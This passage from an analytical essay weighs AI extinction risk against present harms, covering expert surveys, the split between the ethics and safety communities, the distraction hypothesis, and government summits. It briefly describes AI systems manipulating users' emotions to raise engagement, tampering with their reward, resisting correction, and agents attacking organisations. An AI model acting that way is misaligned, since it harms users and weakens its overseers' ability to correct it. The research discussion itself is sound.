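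Lowering either *p* or *r* tenfold reverses the ranking. Two people could therefore agree that extinction is quite likely and still choose differently, because one thinks nobody knows how to prevent it. The share could even be negative if researchers funded to make AI safer also helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

Future generations change the result only if their years are given enough weight. With *p* at 0.1% and *r* at 0.01%, the extinction programme is better only if a future year counts for more than about 30% of a present one. A special duty to the worst off can favour the patients' programme instead. If the patients are poor and the foundation counts each year they gain as four, their programme is worth four million years, more than the extinction programme in the first row.

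The foundation need not give everything to one cause, either. The first million dollars given to a cause may fund much more promising work than the last million. If so, it makes sense to divide the money so that the last dollar given to each cause does about the same amount of good.

### What experts think the probability is

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

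The wording of the question affected the estimates. Other researchers in the same survey were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so they cannot be more likely to happen that way than from AI in general. A third group was asked the general question with a limit of 100 years, and the median stayed at 5%.

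The format of the answer may matter even more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes an experiment in which researchers told people that lightning has a 1 in 300,000 chance of killing them and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people answered in the usual way. AI Impacts, which ran the survey of AI researchers, notes that nobody seems to have repeated this result. It also doubts that people who mean 0.0001% would write 5% when they could write 0% or 1%.

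About 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. People worried about AI may have been more willing to answer, and some critics declined. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich did so because of the survey's focus on existential risk. But the invitation did not mention risk. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines, so the result cannot be due only to enthusiasts for the subject.

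O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, got very different results when they asked researchers an open question in summer 2024 about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the final analysis were about 4% of those invited.

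The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is almost certain to do some harm. The open question measures what is foremost in people's minds, so a low ranking there does not imply a low probability.

Several 2026 surveys again asked for probabilities. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* asked its 59 respondents about extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of Grace and colleagues' question to an audience at Harvard, but asked about "unimpeded" AI advances and had people choose from probability ranges.

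| Survey | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, audience before the event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% |

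Much of this variation probably comes from who answered. People who attend a meeting on existential risk, or go to hear about it at Harvard, are more likely than most to think the risk is high. The definitions can also be interpreted in different ways. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

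Individuals who speak publicly about the risk often give higher figures than the median researcher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance at about 50% without giving a date. These statements show that some people close to the technology are very worried, but they don't show how common that view is.

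Asking AI systems the same question does not add independent evidence. Kauk put Grace and colleagues' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Experts, surveys or forecasts came up in 18% of the models' explanations, so the answers probably reflect an average of what people had written. A user who consults several chatbots could easily mistake their similar answers for a consensus.

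### Putting different harms on one scale

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared present and future concerns directly. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

If organisations took no extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest figure shown for the most severe risks, 21.5%. Even with practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. These include old problems, new economic effects and possible threats to humanity.

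A "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Treating the first two as equal implies that a life is worth only $100,000. An economic slump could easily cost $100 billion, so a 10% chance of catastrophe from unemployment may be much less terrible than a 10% chance of catastrophe from weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels of harm may not be equivalent.

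The probabilities also look high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the real figure should be lower. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures describe expert beliefs, not reliable frequencies.

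### Are the numbers too weak to multiply?

O'Donovan and colleagues think surveys should not ask AI researchers for the probability of extinction. Such questions assume that researchers have special knowledge of the future, and a single average hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In the worked comparison, multiplying a guess about *p* by a guess about *r* gives a precise number of years, even though neither guess is based on a record of past cases.

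AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons to collect them. First, they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Second, a government deciding whether to regulate AI is relying on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of many informed people may be better than its own unstated ones.

The philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather weakened the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against the launch, but their managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while some of its engineers estimated 1 in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch even though too few shuttles had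 flown to determine the risk statistically.

Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to humanity. The median of 5% in Grace and colleagues' survey is 500,000 times higher. Price concludes that anyone who wants to dismiss the danger needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants to investigate it.

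This principle could justify almost anything if people invented large enough disasters, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. If a stranger threatened to destroy a trillion worlds unless you gave him your wallet, even a minuscule chance that he could do it might seem to make paying worthwhile. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But his reply relies on estimates that critics distrust, and the "1 in X" experiment suggests that some of these estimates could fall sharply if people answered in another format.

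Price makes a good case for investigating the risk, but his principle does not determine how to divide a budget. Suppose *p* could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% and *r* anywhere from 0.001% to 0.1%. Ignoring future generations, the extinction programme would then save anywhere from 3,200 years of life to 32 million. The figure for the patients, one million, falls within that range, so these estimates are too wide to rank the two.

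The multiplication is still useful because it shows what each side must believe. Someone who wants to save as many years as possible and prefers to help the patients must think that *p × r* is below 1 in 320,000, and critics can ask why. It also shows that research on *r* may be as valuable as another survey about *p*, since a decision depends equally on both.

### One remedy for several concerns

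The foundation's choice would be easier if the same work reduced both dangers. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, thought this was possible, although they did not consider the AI systems of 2020 an existential threat. For example, a method that keeps a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians might also help people control more powerful systems. They added that problems of fairness and accountability could become existential if AI gained much more influence over the world, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public.

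A method that works on today's AI may fail on later systems and give people a false sense of security. For example, reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch misconduct as models improve. Critch and Krueger therefore treat finding out which methods will keep working as a research problem in its own right. They also discuss possible harmful side effects for each of the 29 research directions they consider.

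Brauner and Chan argue that present harms and extinction risk have common causes: developers do not know how to make AI reliably behave as they intend, and competition without enough accountability encourages organisations to use AI before it is safe. They cite the Dutch tax authority, which used AI-generated risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty.

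They propose four remedies for both kinds of danger: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects. They acknowledge that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

Regulators could give one agency the legal power to inspect both a hospital's software and a frontier model. An audit for racial bias, like the one by Obermeyer and colleagues, needs different experts and methods from a test for deception, but both would depend on that power.

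*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms by who is responsible and whether they acted deliberately. Its six types are harms that nobody in particular is responsible for, effects larger than the developers expected, effects worse than they expected, wilful indifference, criminal use, and use by states as a weapon.

Two of the paper's stories show that harms of very different sizes can belong to the same type. In the first, employers use a free program to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested. Innocent people cannot find work, and some start to steal. The police use the same program to choose suspects, and each arrest leads the program to predict more arrests. In the second, automated companies increasingly trade with one another instead of serving people. They become too important to shut down and eventually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

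The first story ends in discrimination and the second threatens human survival, but no single company is responsible for the whole process in either story. Testing each program separately could miss both problems. Critch and Russell propose institutions that monitor how AI systems interact across the economy and check that people can still shut them down.

Other types need different remedies. In another of their stories, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them anxious about their friends. Its developers could have discovered this by asking users how they felt as well as measuring usage. Asking would not help if a company already knew about the harm and ignored it because the product was profitable. Critch and Russell would address such indifference through industry standards, outside audits and systems whose decisions people can understand.

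### Remedies that conflict

Some remedies reduce one danger while increasing another. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, outside researchers can examine it for bias and small companies can compete with large ones, but criminals can also remove its safeguards. A company that reads users' conversations may catch someone planning to build a weapon, but it also invades everyone else's privacy.

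Even alignment can have this effect. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants is less likely to escape human control, but it is also a better replacement for office workers and a more useful tool for a dictator. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 73% of respondents wanted more resources to go towards preventing people from using AI to seize power. Their preference for more work on takeover by misaligned AI was much weaker.

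Remedies also compete for money and researchers, even when they do not otherwise conflict. The distraction hypothesis makes a separate claim about how people behave, that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms.

Competition between AI companies presents an especially difficult choice. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put both unsafe competition and concentration of power among the five most severe risks. A government could slow the race by licensing only two companies to build frontier models, but this would give those companies more power.

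Suppose, with invented numbers, that licensing reduces the chance of a disaster caused by competition from 10% to 7% and raises the chance of a dangerous concentration of power from 10% to 12%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk falls from 20 points to 19. If concentration of power is twice as bad, the total rises from 30 points to 31, so licensing does more harm than good. The government might change that result by requiring licensed companies to accept public inspectors and sell access to all customers on equal terms.

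## How researchers and the public divide their attention

Many AI ethics researchers think that warnings about extinction draw money, staff and political interest away from present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Surveys and experiments can test at least part of it. The AI ethics and AI safety research communities have come to see each other as rivals.

### How the two communities formed

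Both communities became organised fields in the mid-2010s, as companies began to put AI into everyday use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists research groups from those years, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened in August 2016 and works on alignment, and the AI Now Institute, which opened in November 2017 and studies AI's effects on society.

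Ethics researchers have had two conferences of their own, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to their subject, as *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* notes. They often discuss their newest work in preprints and on internet forums such as LessWrong.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The researchers studied four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. She takes a job building language models, reads safety papers from the forums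 in her spare time, and notices that the community is influencing how companies, journalists and politicians think about AI.

Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed after his exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept growing and now depends less on wealthy donors. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Half a dozen public bodies have entered the field, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

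*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues' work to warn that members of the AI safety community rely heavily on trust and reputation, which may lead them to think alike, and that a fairly small group has a large influence on policy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, these researchers escaped some of the burdens of academia but perhaps lost some of its strengths. For example, they can publish a forum post the day they finish it, but no sceptic from another field has to approve it first. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities out of their study, so it cannot show whether AI safety is more close-knit than AI ethics.

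### The view from AI ethics

The open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause training cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the paper, objected to the letter. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published their reply. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

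These researchers also object to how companies have treated them. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the problems of language models. Lazar and Nelson observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with their existing products. Bender called talk of a "schism" ahistorical in the title of a 2023 essay, because the word implies that the two groups were once united.

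*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the complaints that AI ethics and AI safety researchers make about each other. Ethics researchers accuse the safety community of assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. They also see it as a group of mostly affluent, highly educated white men who claim to speak for humanity. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss the danger with insults instead of arguments, for example by calling language models "spicy autocorrect". Some also dispute that their field gets more than its share of funding.

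Bristow and colleagues find that a disagreement about facts underlies the insults between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their values also tend to differ. Much safety research aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas ethics research gives priority to those who are worst off now. Agreeing on the probability of extinction would therefore narrow the dispute but might not end it.

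Bristow and colleagues warn that these camps are stereotypes. Many people hold views from both, and both camps support many of the same rules. By September 2026, the public debate also had more than two sides. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* distinguishes among safety campaigners, effective altruists, AI ethicists, populist conservatives and enthusiasts who want AI to develop faster.

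### How separate are their research networks?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove those not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers.

The researchers classed a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list (such as "reward hacking"), pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list (such as "algorithmic bias"), and mixed otherwise. They then classed each author in the same way, by combining the scores of that author's papers.

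The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations take place within one community. If people in two groups of similar size chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50%, so this looks like a strong preference for working within one's own community. But there are two problems with this result.

The first is what happened to the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. For every 100 links between the two groups, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

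*(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%*

The published figure therefore fits a count with only two groups and no mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller cannot have just dropped the mixed authors, because then there would be no links between the groups. Any paper written jointly by a safety author and an ethics author would make at least one of them mixed. Mixed authors may have made up half the network. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each of them to one side, but they do not explain how.

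The second problem is that the method makes co-authors look alike. If two people write two papers on fairness together and nothing else, those papers both label them as pure ethics authors and connect them as collaborators. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, and found less collaboration within groups. But shuffling also removes the resemblance that the method creates, so the check cannot isolate a real preference for working within one's own community.

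The 51% is not reliable either. The safety list includes "validation" and "interpretability", and the ethics list includes "transparency", so a study of biased hiring could count as mixed because it mentioned validation. In a test on papers labelled by hand, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but whether a paper was classed as safety or ethics still depended on the keywords.

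Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking someone in safety to someone in ethics. The figure was 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. A few prolific people connect almost any research network, so this result shows very little about safety and ethics in particular. It is easily quoted as 5% of papers accounting for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers.

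The paper's best evidence for a gap is how many pairs of researchers a short chain connects. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. There is probably a gap between the communities, but it is smaller than the 83.1% figure suggests.

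AI ethics and AI safety researchers study many of the same subjects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Both groups study misuse, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of understanding how a model reaches its answers. Almost all the work on algorithms that manage employees, or on people's inability to appeal against automated decisions, is in the ethics papers, while self-improving agents and collusion between agents appear almost only in the safety papers. The two groups often want different things from research on the same subject. An ethics researcher may ask whether a rejected loan applicant gets an explanation she can act on, while a safety researcher may want to inspect the model's internal workings for signs of deception.

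Safety and ethics papers have also become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. Some of this similarity may be superficial, since researchers increasingly write with the same AI tools.

### What 383 safety papers were about

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed research to see whether AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After screening, they sorted the remaining 383 into eight types of risk. The table lists the types from most to least common, with invented examples.

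| Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A program misreads a road sign covered in snow |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell why a model rejected an application |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the users need |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent pursues a goal its developers did not intend |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot breaks something while learning by trial and error |
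| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an image to fool a classifier |
| Non-stationary distributions | A model trained on last year's fraud misses this year's |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

The few papers that directly discuss extinction belong to the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary engineering safety.

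But their choices about what to include made this result more likely. They acknowledge leaving out most preprints and company research, as well as forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Searching for "robust" brings in many papers about noisy data, while searching for "fair" or "biased" would have brought in more work on discrimination. They also excluded papers that applied only to one narrow field, which could rule out an audit of a single hospital program even if the program had endangered patients.

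The review is good evidence that a lot of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it cannot show what share of the field that research makes up. It is also dated. The search took place on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it missed almost all research on today's agents.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All three ran between February and June 2024.

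Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

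The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted *P* is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
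| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The experiments gave little evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Ratings for immediate harm fell only in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the first experiment, the headlines made people more worried about immediate harms, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes it seem more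 dangerous.

In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because an existential harm could mean the end of humanity. Some people may have been unable to imagine such a loss, or the scale's maximum of ten may have kept them from rating it higher.

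The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people care much less about bias or misinformation. But the distraction hypothesis is mostly about institutions, which have limited time and money. A participant can rate both dangers ten out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for one bill cannot pass two, and a foundation that gives an extra million dollars to one cause has a million less for the others. Editors also have limited space, and if they print a story about extinction instead of one about a biased hiring program, readers may never learn about the program. Hoes and Gilardi chose what each participant read, so they could not observe whether stories about extinction displace others. An experiment in which people divided a fixed budget among several harms would come closer to testing these tradeoffs.

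Institutions' actions in 2023 give the hypothesis little support. After months of publicity about extinction, President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October that also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The British government's AI safety summit that November fits the hypothesis better, since three of its four discussions of risks covered dangers related to existential risk.

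These cases don't settle the question, because nobody knows what the White House or the Ford Foundation would have done without the publicity. Work on present harms may have received more money than before but less than it otherwise would have.

### Which warnings move people?

People can worry about AI without treating it as a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In other polls, about 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. People therefore seem about equally worried by each of these dangers when asked about them separately. But when the five-country survey asked people to rank problems, they ranked AI below war, climate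 change, mental health and unemployment.

Trippenbach and colleagues studied which worries might lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. With this method, people must choose between dangers they might score equally on a rating scale.

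Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the weakest or second-weakest theme for most groups, although it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Three messages are not many to judge a theme by. Mental health scored low mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people chose its messages as the best about as often as the worst. A better-written message about extinction might also have done better. The scores are relative, so extinction may still move people even though it came last. People who find a message compelling may still do nothing. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about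 jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a reason for political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, believe existential risk is real. They propose using public concern about jobs and children to build support for laws that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This reverses the distraction hypothesis, because attention to present harms would help prevent future ones. Ethics researchers might still object. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* warns that one community can borrow the other's concerns as cover without changing its own priorities. A law that stops chatbots from forming romantic attachments with teenagers would protect some children but do little to keep a superintelligent system under control.

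### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

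Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

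Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, argue that Coxon's resignation drew vastly more attention than the agents' attacks on Hugging Face and other organisations that summer. They are not surprised, because hacking is in the news every day and these attacks did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas the end of humanity is a frightening idea that anyone can grasp. Safety researchers were also eager to talk to journalists once there was a story, and the public learned that executives who feared a catastrophe were still racing to build superintelligence. In their view, the media reward speculative warnings, such as Coxon's prediction, over better-supported ones, such as those based on attacks that had already happened.

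Polls can test only part of this, because they measure what people worry about, not how many articles they have read. The surveys by Hoes and Gilardi and by Trippenbach and colleagues also took place before the resignation. To compare the two events properly, someone would have to count news stories or ask the same people about both.

The polls suggest that a burst of publicity may not change people's priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup surveys in which only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. In a survey of 1,000 people, that is five, and a rise to ten after a dramatic resignation could easily be chance, so a poll of this kind can reliably detect only a very large shift. Internet searches respond faster. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letter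 and the statement on extinction in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Coxon's impact is compatible with the message test, in which existential risk came last, because catching people's attention is different from persuading them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues think that a bold warning of death attracts notice but that most people then push it out of their minds. Unlike a one-sentence message, Coxon's story also had a named insider who had given up his job.

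His warning may have mattered more to powerful people than to the public. Texas Public Radio credits it with prompting Dario Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown, though Anthropic's leaders had already called for one. The same month, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon appeared at a conference in Washington to demand restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator. He has also campaigned on job losses, child safety and the power of technology companies.

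## How governments and companies draw the boundary

Sanders and Bannon can both demand restrictions on AI without agreeing on which harms to prevent, but officials who write a law or a budget have to be more specific. Several governments have described the dangers of AI broadly, then given money or legal force to work on only some of them.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the event, the government acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and suggested defining it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The government counted accidents as well as intentional harm, whether to one person or to the whole world, and included psychological and economic damage as well as physical injury. The definition would therefore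 cover harm from both a biased hiring program and a rogue superintelligence.

The summit itself covered much less. The government limited it mainly to two risks from frontier models: misuse, such as help with biological attacks, and loss of control. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and international bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe. It said it wanted to avoid duplicating work under way elsewhere, not to minimise these dangers.

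The UK government's discussion paper for the delegates, *Frontier AI*, did cover societal harms, including labour market disruption, bias and a degraded information environment. Its other two groups of risks were misuse and loss of control. The paper was not official policy, which made it easier to include topics that the summit would not discuss. The summit's boundary divided false information awkwardly. Deliberate disinformation campaigns were on the agenda because the UK government classed them as misuse, but a chatbot mistakenly recommending a toxic substance as medicine was excluded as a societal harm.

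The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They began with a long list of concerns, including fairness, privacy, bias and human rights, and called all of them critically important. They then described "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, meaning misuse and loss of control, and said they were especially concerned about these risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their plans for joint research and policy covered only frontier risks.

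John Tasioulas' complaint that the declaration stretched "safety" to cover almost all values therefore applies more to its opening than to its plans. The governments named nearly every concern but agreed to work together on only a few, and the declaration imposed no legal duties even on those.

### From "safety" to "action" and "impact"

Later summits brought back many of the subjects Britain had left out, mostly under other names. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and organised it around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety fell mainly under the theme of trust in AI.

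The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with "people, planet and progress" as its guiding themes. One of its seven working groups covered "safe and trusted AI", and the others covered subjects such as skills, access to computing power, science and economic development. Jobs and inequality, which had been marginal at earlier summits, were now central, and frontier risk had become less prominent. Delegates who wanted governments to address all three kinds of danger could welcome the broader agenda, but it left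 less time for loss of control.

### The safety institutes and their new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes during the week of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the British institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. The institute's early tests covered both dangerous capabilities and bias in model outputs.

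The American institute's first mandate was especially wide. The US Department of Commerce wanted it to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to help researchers with both known impacts and emerging risks. In its May 2024 vision for the institute, the department reasoned that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute also asked the outside researchers in its consortium to help find and fix models that discriminated by race, sex, age or wealth.

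Britain was the first to rename its institute. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and announced a new team on criminal misuse.

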